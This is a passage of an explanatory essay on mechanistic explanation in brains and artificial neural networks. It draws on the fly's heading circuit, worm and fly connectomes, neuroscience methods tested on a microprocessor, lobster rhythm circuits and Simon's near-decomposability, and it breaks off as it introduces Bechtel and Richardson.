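# Explaining Brains and Neural Networks One Mechanism at a Time

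## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what would a single global map be?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the result. Biologists use this kind of explanation to show how cells build proteins and how nerves carry signals. In the 2020s, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability took the same approach to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. Brains and large networks contain far more interacting parts than anyone can follow at once, so researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether this piecemeal work could add up to one account of the whole system, and whether it needs to.

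A walking fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. A ring of "compass" neurons in its brain holds a small patch of activity, and the patch's position on the ring follows the fly's heading. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) explain that the patch holds together because compass neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another, while broad inhibition keeps the rest of the ring quiet. When the fly turns, other neurons push the patch around the ring. They can do this because their outputs land slightly to one side of the compass neurons that drive them, as reported in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017).

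The phenomenon, meaning the specific behaviour or capacity to be explained, is keeping track of heading. The parts are the two groups of neurons, and their activities include exciting, inhibiting and responding to turns. The organisation is the ring and the sideways offset in the wiring. Organisation matters as much as the parts. If the turn-sensitive neurons connected straight back to the cells that drive them, every part would still be there, but the patch would not move.

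Most later work starts from the definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. An entity is a thing, such as a molecule or a cell, and an activity is something it does, such as binding or rotating. Philosophers have since loosened the definition. The minimal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) doesn't require regularity, so a process that happens only once can have a mechanism too. It still requires parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon.

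### Explaining by laws and explaining by mechanisms

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation relied on general laws rather than mechanisms. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury dips briefly and then climbs. The circumstances are the hot water and the glass tube partly full of mercury. The laws state that glass and mercury expand with heat, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the glass expands first, making room for the mercury to drop, and that the mercury rises once the heat reaches it. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the deduction be valid, that the laws be necessary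 to it, and that the premises be testable and true. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened.

That last claim ran into problems. A flagpole's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this example and another, the ideal gas law. The law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it is itself a description of how they expand. An explanation has to describe the gas's molecules and their collisions.

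Biology raised a further difficulty because it has few laws of the required kind. Under Mendel's rule, each of two versions of a gene has an even chance of reaching a sperm or egg cell, but there are known exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, some philosophers count such rules as laws anyway, so the shortage of strict laws does not settle the matter. Machamer and colleagues go further and hold that explanations come from the activities that keep regularities going, not from the regularities themselves.

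A mechanist could accept nearly all of the thermometer story, since it names parts, puts their changes in order and describes what each one does. Mechanists and defenders of the law-based view disagree about whether the story explains the result because the result follows from laws or because the heating and expanding produced it. In practice, this means a neuroscientist's explanation can be perfectly good without including a law.

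### Neurons, synapses and parts within parts

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It typically receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends brief pulses, called action potentials or spikes, down a fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At a chemical synapse, the arriving pulse makes the first cell release neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. This makes the second cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition), depending on the transmitter and the receptor.

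Machamer and colleagues use one small stage of this process to show what a step-by-step mechanism looks like. At rest, the inside of a neuron sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that can open to let sodium ions in. A change in voltage spreading along the axon repels positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the protein. The corkscrew rotates and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped sections of the protein then move into the pore, where their pattern of charges makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium flows in, and the voltage inside rises to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

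The opening of a channel is part of the mechanism of this voltage change. The voltage change is part of the mechanism of signalling at synapses, which is part of the mechanism of the fly's compass. Philosophers call these levels of mechanism. A part's activity is at a lower level than the whole system's activity when the first helps make up the second. Levels in this sense are local. A sodium channel in a fly's leg has no level relative to a compass neuron, because neither is a working part of the other. Size does not define levels, although a part can never be larger than its whole.

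Every explanation has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point depends on the field. Molecular neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions and don't go on to the quantum physics of chemical bonds. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and expect the stopping point to move as a science changes. They also deny that explanation relies only on lower levels. Someone who knew every movement of the sodium channel but nothing about spikes would not know what the channel contributes.

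Many accounts of mechanisms have gaps. Machamer and colleagues call an account with a missing stage a "mechanism sketch." The account of the mammalian sense of direction was a sketch when Noorman and colleagues wrote. Researchers had long recorded neurons that track the direction of a mammal's head, but had not been able to measure how those neurons connect to one another.

An account can also be complete, easy to follow and false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, that each kind of amino acid fits its own kind of hole, and that the order of the holes therefore fixes the order of amino acids in a protein. Biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, varies little between species whose DNA varies a great deal, so its holes were unlikely to explain such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues accept that Watson's proposal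 made protein synthesis intelligible even though it was wrong, which suggests that a feeling of understanding is weak evidence of having found the mechanism.

### Relevant to what?

A mechanism's boundary depends on the phenomenon being explained. A part belongs to the mechanism only if it contributes to that phenomenon, so "relevant" here always means relevant to a stated phenomenon, not important in general.

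If we ask how the fly steers towards a goal, rather than how it tracks its heading, the whole compass becomes one component among several. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) describes other neurons that appear to encode the fly's goal direction, and steering neurons that drive turns to the left or right. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) concerns a cell called DNa02, which lies outside the compass and whose activity predicts large turns. An explanation of steering has to include cells like DNa02, though an explanation of how the compass holds its bearing can leave them out.

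Something can be essential to the brain without being part of the mechanism that produces a particular phenomenon. The brain cannot survive without its blood supply, and blood flow rises when people perform mental tasks, but the increase does not explain how they perform them. Researchers need tests that distinguish the working parts of a mechanism from things that merely accompany the phenomenon. Most of these tests involve interfering with a part and observing what happens.

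Researchers therefore need to choose a phenomenon specific enough to tell which parts of the system belong to its mechanism. "How does memory work?" is too vague for that. Asking how people encode memories of events is better, though researchers may have to split even that question if the brain handles the order of events differently from their location. The answer to each narrower question is a partial explanation, which describes the mechanism behind one phenomenon and leaves the rest of the system undescribed.

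Some philosophers doubt that mechanistic explanation suits brains at all. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* describes Michael Silberstein's argument that properties of whole brain networks constrain what any region does and are partly insensitive to the details of the wiring, so taking the brain apart would miss them. If mechanists reply that a part can be spread across the whole brain, Silberstein answers that the word "mechanism" then covers nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for spread-out parts but still excludes a good deal. For example, the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle have a definite arrangement, but the puzzle is not a mechanism because they do nothing to one another. The strength of Silberstein's objection depends on how far a brain's subsystems can be separated, which experiments have to determine.

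### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by way of many simple units, which are also called neurons by a loose analogy. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by numbers called weights, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training, an automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody chooses the weights one by one, the program still needs explaining even though its makers can read every number in it.

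Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of words or word fragments. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which determine which positions in the text to draw information from and carry that information to the position the model is working on.

Engineers design a network's neurons, layers and attention heads. Interpretability researchers also look for parts that form during training, called features and circuits. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, researchers use "feature" both for a property that a network represents, such as being a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the internal pattern that represents it. That pattern might be one neuron's activation. More often, researchers describe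 it as a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. Each point in that space is a possible set of activations.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats a network as a graph and a circuit as a subset of its nodes and weighted connections, chosen because they do a coherent job. In an early example from an image classifier, a curve detector feeds into detectors for more complicated shapes. A circuit is the network's counterpart of the fly's compass, and an account of either explains only part of the system. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that most current research in the field covers such fragments and falls short of a holistic understanding of any network.

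### Three things a global map could be

A global map would be one account of a whole system that could be used to answer every explanatory question about it. Researchers in explainable AI use "global" in a narrower sense, for an explanation of a model's overall behaviour rather than of a single prediction. People who argue about whether a global map is possible often mean different things by it.

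Some people use "global map" to mean a complete record of the system, perhaps with a simulation that reproduces everything it does. This already exists for artificial networks, since a developer with the weights can run the network on any input and read every activation. For a brain, it would require a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, and a great deal of information about how the cells behave. A complete record would leave nothing out, and a good simulation would allow experiments that no living animal could undergo. But it is unclear whether having either would amount to understanding anything.

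Others mean a single decomposition, one division of the system into parts that is correct whatever the question. Interpretability researchers sometimes write as though they were looking for this, and speak of the "true" features of a network. Williams and colleagues argue against assuming that such a decomposition exists. Part of their evidence is feature splitting, in which changing the settings of a common tool for finding features produces a finer or coarser set. Researchers have no principled way to choose between these sets. Many in the field think this means they haven't found the right set yet. Williams and colleagues suspect that there may be no right set, only divisions that suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

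Williams and colleagues also appeal to levels of mechanism, but the existence of levels doesn't rule out a single decomposition. Channels within neurons within circuits could all belong to one large, nested list of parts, which each researcher reads at the level of detail their question requires. A single decomposition would fail if a system's divisions cut across one another, so that the boundaries that suit one question run through the middle of the parts that suit another. Williams and colleagues mention cross-cutting models, but whether brains and networks require them is an empirical question.

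A global map could also be a unifying theory, a small set of principles from which the system's behaviour follows. Hempel and Oppenheim took their model of such a theory from physics, where Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws and the Earth's mass and radius. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher later made unification central to explanation. In their view, science explains by accounting for more with fewer unexplained facts or patterns of argument. A unifying theory need not list a system's parts, just as Newton's laws apply to every planet without listing the planets.

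Someone can reject one of these and accept another. An engineer who holds all of a model's weights has the complete record but may not know how to divide the model into meaningful parts. A neuroscientist may think the brain has exactly one correct set of parts but that nobody will ever finish recording them. Someone can also consistently hope for a general theory of how training shapes networks while expecting every trained network to need its own list of circuits.

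Different evidence is therefore relevant to each. The value of a complete record depends on what wiring diagrams and simulations have explained, and on what anyone could guarantee about an AI system after examining only some of it. The case for a single decomposition depends on how separable a system's parts are, whether trained networks have natural parts, and whether experiments can single out one explanation. Disputes about how much detail an explanation needs, and about how partial explanations fit together, matter mainly to the hope for a unifying theory.

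## Would a complete wiring diagram or simulation explain a brain?

Neuroscientists have had a nearly complete map of one animal's neurons and synapses since 1986. The animal is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons in its usual, hermaphrodite form. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes how the mappers spent a decade tracing cells with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images. If a complete wiring diagram were enough to explain a nervous system, little about the worm's should surprise researchers by now.

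The worm's wiring map is a good source of hypotheses. For example, biologists had linked a neuron called AVJ to forward movement after egg-laying, but AVJ also has synapses onto AVD, a neuron associated with backing away from a stimulus. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) switched AVJ on with light and AVD responded, which suggests that AVJ helps to coordinate backward movement too. But nobody has managed to work out the worm's behaviour from the map alone. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) concludes that the connections cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), who worked on gaps in the original map, had already warned in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that wiring was probably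 necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

A wiring diagram leaves out a lot. An electron microscope image shows where two cells meet, but often not how strong the connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. It also doesn't show neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them.

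Randi and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time with a laser and recorded calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, in the other neurons of the head. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. They then ran the same experiment on a simulation built from the connectome, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one, but the overall agreement was poor. The simulation had an R² below 0, where 1 is a perfect match, so its predictions were worse than guessing the same average response for every pair.

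To check whether wrong connection strengths were to blame, the team let the strengths and signs take whatever values best fitted the measurements, but allowed only connections in the diagram. The match improved but was still poor. Mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides matched the wiring better than normal worms did, though still not well. So some of the influence between neurons that the diagram misses travels outside the synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) drafts a second map for this "wireless" signalling and finds a dense network with its own hubs, several of them neurons that few people had studied.

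The worms in Randi and colleagues' experiments could not crawl and were less active than normal ones, which may explain part of the mismatch. The result still challenges the view that wiring alone is enough, because the worm's nervous system is tiny and researchers have had its connectome longer than any other.

### The fly's map and its simulations

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. FlyWire, a project led from Princeton University, published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and people corrected its mistakes.

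That map covers only the brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps the brain together with the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which adds about 20,000 neurons. The study found that most of the sensory influence on motor neurons comes from the same part of the body. Longer pathways link these local loops. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the central nervous system of a male fly, which has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A mouse has roughly 700 times as many neurons as a fly, and researchers have so far mapped only parts of its brain.

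In a few cases the fly's wiring has suggested a mechanism that recordings alone had not revealed. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of inhibitory neuron in the visual system, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, and two types of cell, LC10a and LC10c, that carry signals about fly-sized objects. TuTuA1 takes input from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, while TuTuA2 does the reverse, so each route suppresses the other, like a toggle switch. The wiring also connected the switch to neurons involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that a fly's aggressive state would act through it. They used light to make flies aggressive and found that the aggression did depend on the switch. The explanation started from the wiring map, but it needed an experiment to confirm it and covers only one phenomenon.

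To get from wiring to activity, somebody has to add rules for how neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used some of the simplest rules available. In their simulation of 127,400 neurons, each cell's voltage v changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

where V_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, v leaks back to its resting value. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a short delay, g jumps up or down in every neuron it contacts, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and then fades. That 0.275 was the only number the team had to choose. Everything else came from the connectome, from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, or from earlier work on flies.

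They first tested the simulation on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in 1 run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. In the simulation, 11 of these types had made MN9 fire. In real flies, 10 of those 11 lifted the proboscis, as did 4 of the other 95. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, and always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. Without those 106 types, the figure is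 84%, which is still remarkable for a model with one adjustable number.

Their work on grooming shows how a simulation can contribute to an explanation. Two groups of sensory neurons in the fly's antennae have synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. In the simulation, only the first group strongly excited this neuron, though the wiring diagram suggests that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the simulation's result before anybody knew the reason for it. To find the reason, the team experimented on the simulation much as one would on an animal, only faster. They found three apparently inhibitory neurons that take input from the second group and connect to the same target. When they silenced those three in the simulation, the second group could excite the target as well, though they had not yet tried this in a fly.

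Some of the model's errors seem to come from what it leaves out. No neuron in the model fires without input, so an inhibitory neuron activated on its own has nothing to suppress. The team attributes two of the wrong predictions to this. Another error involved Usnea, a cell type that flies need to start feeding on sugar. Usnea appears to work through neuropeptides, which neither the fly's wiring diagram nor the worm's includes.

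Several groups have since used the fly's connectome to control a simulated body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* (2025) describes an artificial network with the connectome's structure that makes a simulated fly walk and turn. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the start-up Eon Systems connected a simulation of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual fly in 2026. The company says it is the first to produce several behaviours this way. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) traces that work back to Shiu and colleagues' model. Lifelike movement is weaker evidence than tested predictions about particular neurons, because a virtual fly could walk well for reasons that have little to do with how flies walk, especially if its developers trained part of the system,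 as developers normally do with graph neural networks.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

It is hard to tell whether a method for explaining brains works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram, and a simulation good enough to run the original games.

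The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game as it started up, with nobody playing, and could record the state of every transistor and wire throughout.

Students of electrical engineering learn the correct explanation of how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and turns on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead anyone towards this explanation.

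"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first analyzed the chip's wiring. An algorithm designed to sort neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor in one region. Some of the types matched real functions, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the groupings came nowhere near showing how the processor works.

Next they tried ablation, which means removing or silencing a component to see what changes. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each of those 186 belongs to a general-purpose part, such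 as an adder, that only one game needed while starting up. It would therefore be wrong to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor, even if forcing it on stops only that game.

Neuroscientists also look for what makes a neuron fire. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The five examples they present have no direct connection with brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, which also affected the picture.

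Statistics on groups of transistors did no better. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet assuming that transistors were independent gave very poor predictions of how many would switch together. Recordings from brains show the same combination. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms that resembled brain waves and differed from region to region, but on the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

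They also used Granger causality, a test of whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity. Some of the links it found were real, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its sums, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Last, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip could not work without these signals, but finding them does little to show how it adds two numbers.

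The measurements were all correct, and the mistakes came from inferring what a part does from what its activity correlates with, or from which game fails without it. Starting a game is a poor phenomenon to explain because it involves a great many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think the ablations would have been more useful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. They add that getting a brain to do only one thing is very hard.

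Jonas and Kording list many differences between the chip and an evolved brain that critics could raise, but they argue that most of these should make the chip easier to analyse. They see little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years. Its transistors are identical, have three terminals each and never behave randomly, whereas neurons come in hundreds of types, are noisy and typically have thousands of inputs. Brains also have backup routes and can reorganise after damage.

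The critics' objection to the ablation result is reasonable. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine and the games are programs it reads from memory, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong. Much of what a fly does, by contrast, depends on dedicated wiring, and ablating a single type of neuron in its grooming circuit reduces grooming. The objection is weaker against the other results. The chip produced misleading rhythms and misleading responses to brightness without any of a brain's complications, and a brain has more ways to produce them. Jonas and Kording have shown that standard methods can fail to produce an explanation from perfect data even when a clear one exists, but not that these methods fail on every brain circuit.

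### Many circuits with the same rhythm

The chip's designers fixed how every transistor behaves, but the behavior of neurons and synapses seems to be much less fixed. In lobsters, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to very strong. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

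The bursts came in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They kept only the circuits that fell within the lobsters' range on all 15, which left 452,516, or 2.2% of all the circuits.

The survivors differed widely. All 150 combinations of neuron versions appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with almost the same output in which every displayed conductance differs at least threefold. The seventh synapse was almost always weak in the circuits that worked, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

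Circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different properties. This reverse case matters more for connectomes, because even a wiring diagram that included the exact strength of every synapse would not determine what such a circuit does.

A complete record of one lobster would list the strength of every synapse accurately, but it would not show that one of them has to be weak while the others can vary widely. Prinz and colleagues found this by comparing millions of circuits, nearly all of which do not exist in any real animal.

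Prinz and colleagues modeled simplified circuits, and the range of settings that work in a model may be wider than the range found in lobsters. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real circuits vary this much. Prinz and colleagues noted that a real circuit has to keep working while various chemicals alter its neurons, which could rule out many of the combinations of settings. Later researchers have used the variety to look for general rules. *Rhythmic circuit function* finds that, across 100 different circuits with similar output, the rhythm withstands changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own conductances.

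### Fully specified and still not understood

We can always blame missing data when we fail to explain a brain, but not when we fail to explain an artificial network, because we can inspect all of its weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training gives the network millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

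Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to compressibility. Noughts and crosses can unfold in 255,168 ways, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has no such short list, because however many rules a player has learnt, the remaining ones would still improve their game a lot. They think recognising objects is more like Go, because much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from anything simpler. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. A system that knows such things has to store them, so a description short enough for a person to grasp will leave most of them out and won't perform well.

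Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure that let physicists ignore individual gas molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison, since gas molecules are interchangeable and keep no lasting trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. The comparison holds for some networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so a small set of equations captures its behaviour. However, that network is linear and hasn't learnt about objects in the world.

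Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on the premise that understanding requires a compact description. They support this by saying it has been true so far, but leave open that people or future AI systems might find another way. Their argument is about explaining everything a network can do. A simple behaviour can have a short explanation, which they accept for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head moves. They also allow that brains might be more modular than trained networks, and therefore easier to explain.

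They advise studying how brains develop and learn rather than what brains end up containing, because the learning rules may be short even when the result isn't. In effect, they give up on the complete record as an explanation but still hope for a unifying theory.

### How the fly's compass works

The fly's sense of heading is a good test case, because researchers have a full wiring diagram of the circuit and an explanation that most of them accept. Theorists proposed that explanation, a network called a ring attractor, decades before anyone had identified such a circuit in a brain. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a disturbance. A ring attractor has a ring of these patterns, one for each direction the animal could face.

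Noorman and colleagues write the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron j as

W = J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)

where θ_j and θ_k are the headings the two neurons prefer. The cosine is largest when the headings match, so J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar preferences excite one another. J_I, which is negative and the same for every pair, is the broad inhibition that confines the activity to one patch. If the ring has a great many neurons, every position on it is equivalent and the patch can rest at any of them. It stays there when the fly stands still.

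When the fly turns, extra connections become active with strength v sin(θ_j − θ_k), where v is the speed of the turn. The sine is positive on one side of the patch and negative on the other, so neurons at one edge receive more excitation, those at the opposite edge receive less, and the patch slides along the ring. A faster turn moves it faster. When the turn ends, v is zero and the patch stays in its new position.

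Imaging of the fly's brain matches this closely. Noorman and colleagues recorded the compass neurons, which meet in a doughnut-shaped structure, while flies walked in the dark on a ball floating on air. When a fly stood still, its patch of activity could stay in place for several seconds, and it did not tend to slide towards particular headings. Some flies tracked their turns better than others, perhaps partly because of the ball.

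Watching the patch cannot show that these neurons sustain it, since they might be copying a signal from somewhere else. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). They used light to replace the patch in a flying fly with an artificial one, which the circuit maintained and moved much as it would a natural one. If the neurons were only copying a heading signal, the patch should have returned to the original heading.

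The theory and Kim and colleagues' experiment both came before the detailed wiring diagram. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017), a model of the region built from spiking neurons behaved like a ring attractor. The main contribution of *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (2021) was to check the hypothesis cell by cell. The neurons that should form the ring do connect back to one another, in a pattern that is consistent all the way round, as the theory requires.

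The connectome also revealed two classes of neuron that connect only at the edges of the network. The theory did not need them because its ring has no ends, but one of the two structures that house the fly's circuit is shaped like a handlebar and has two. The study suggests that these neurons help close the gap that would otherwise exist in the ring.

The anatomy was also puzzling because the argument that the patch can rest anywhere assumes a very large number of neurons, and the fly has far fewer than theorists thought necessary. In a small ring, some positions should be more stable than others, so the patch should drift towards them when the fly stops and fail to register slow turns. Noorman and colleagues saw neither effect in the flies that tracked their heading well.

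There is a mathematical solution, because a ring of N neurons has N − 3 values of J_E at which every position becomes equally stable. With six neurons, the values are 12, 4 and 2.4. At these settings the same number of neurons stays active wherever the patch sits, because one joins at the front as another drops out at the back. But a small ring has to be tuned precisely, and noise or a slight error in the connections brings the favoured positions back. We can't tell from the connectome whether real flies are tuned this way, because counting synapses doesn't reveal how strongly they act.

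## When can one part be studied apart from the rest?

Noorman and colleagues explained the fly's compass, a ring of neurons, while leaving out nearly all of the fly's brain. Their equations represent everything outside the ring with a single number, how fast the fly is turning. This is reasonable only if neurons outside the ring, other than those that signal turning, affect the ring's neurons much less than the ring's neurons affect one another.

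In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. The weaker interactions still matter, but they act slowly, so researchers can study one subsystem on its own for some purposes.

### Heat in four rooms

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ from one another for days.

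A smaller version shows why. Take four rooms in a row, with thin walls between rooms 1 and 2 and between rooms 3 and 4, and a thick wall in the middle. Heat crosses a thin wall at a rate of 1 for each degree of difference, and crosses the thick wall at a rate of 0.01. The temperatures of the first two rooms then change according to

dT₁/dt = T₂ − T₁

dT₂/dt = (T₁ − T₂) + 0.01(T₃ − T₂)

and rooms 3 and 4 obey the same equations in mirror image.

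Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the temperature difference between rooms 1 and 2 changes. If we ignore the small term, this is −2(T₁ − T₂). One room cools while the other warms, so the difference shrinks at a rate of 2 and halves every 0.35 units of time. Only heat crossing the thick wall can change the average temperature of a pair. Once each pair has evened out, the gap between the two averages shrinks at a rate of about 0.01 and takes about 69 units of time to halve.

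Suppose the rooms start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. After 3 units of time, rooms 1 and 2 have nearly equalised at about 24.7 degrees, and rooms 3 and 4 at about 5.3. After 69 units, the pairs are at about 20 and 10 degrees. Eventually all four rooms reach 15.

Someone who studied rooms 1 and 2 and ignored the others would predict 25 degrees. That is almost right at first but wrong by 5 degrees after 69 units of time and by 10 degrees in the end. To correct the prediction, they would need the average temperature of rooms 3 and 4, but they could ignore which was warmer. Swapping those rooms' starting temperatures would change the later temperature of rooms 1 and 2 by less than 0.03 degrees.

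Simon generalises both results. Over a short period, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, it depends only on some aggregate of their behaviour, such as an average. Whether we can study a part separately therefore depends on the timescale of the question. We can study the ring largely on its own to explain how the fly's patch of activity stays in place for a few seconds. But explaining how the ring's connections came to have the right strengths may well involve other parts of the fly, because that happens over a longer period.

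Simon accepts that very few conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable, but he thinks such systems are common in nature. He supports this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon calculates that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He doesn't apply that figure to biology, but he concludes that complex organisms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on.

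The story is about how complex things come to exist. It gives less reason to think that their units stay loosely connected afterwards, because evolution can keep adapting them to one another. Simon also worries that his evidence comes from a biased sample, the systems that people have managed to understand. A complex system without this structure would be very hard to describe, and we might not even notice it.

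### Dividing the work and finding the parts

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) describe two strategies that biologists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations and the system itself into parts. Localisation assigns each operation to the part that performs it.

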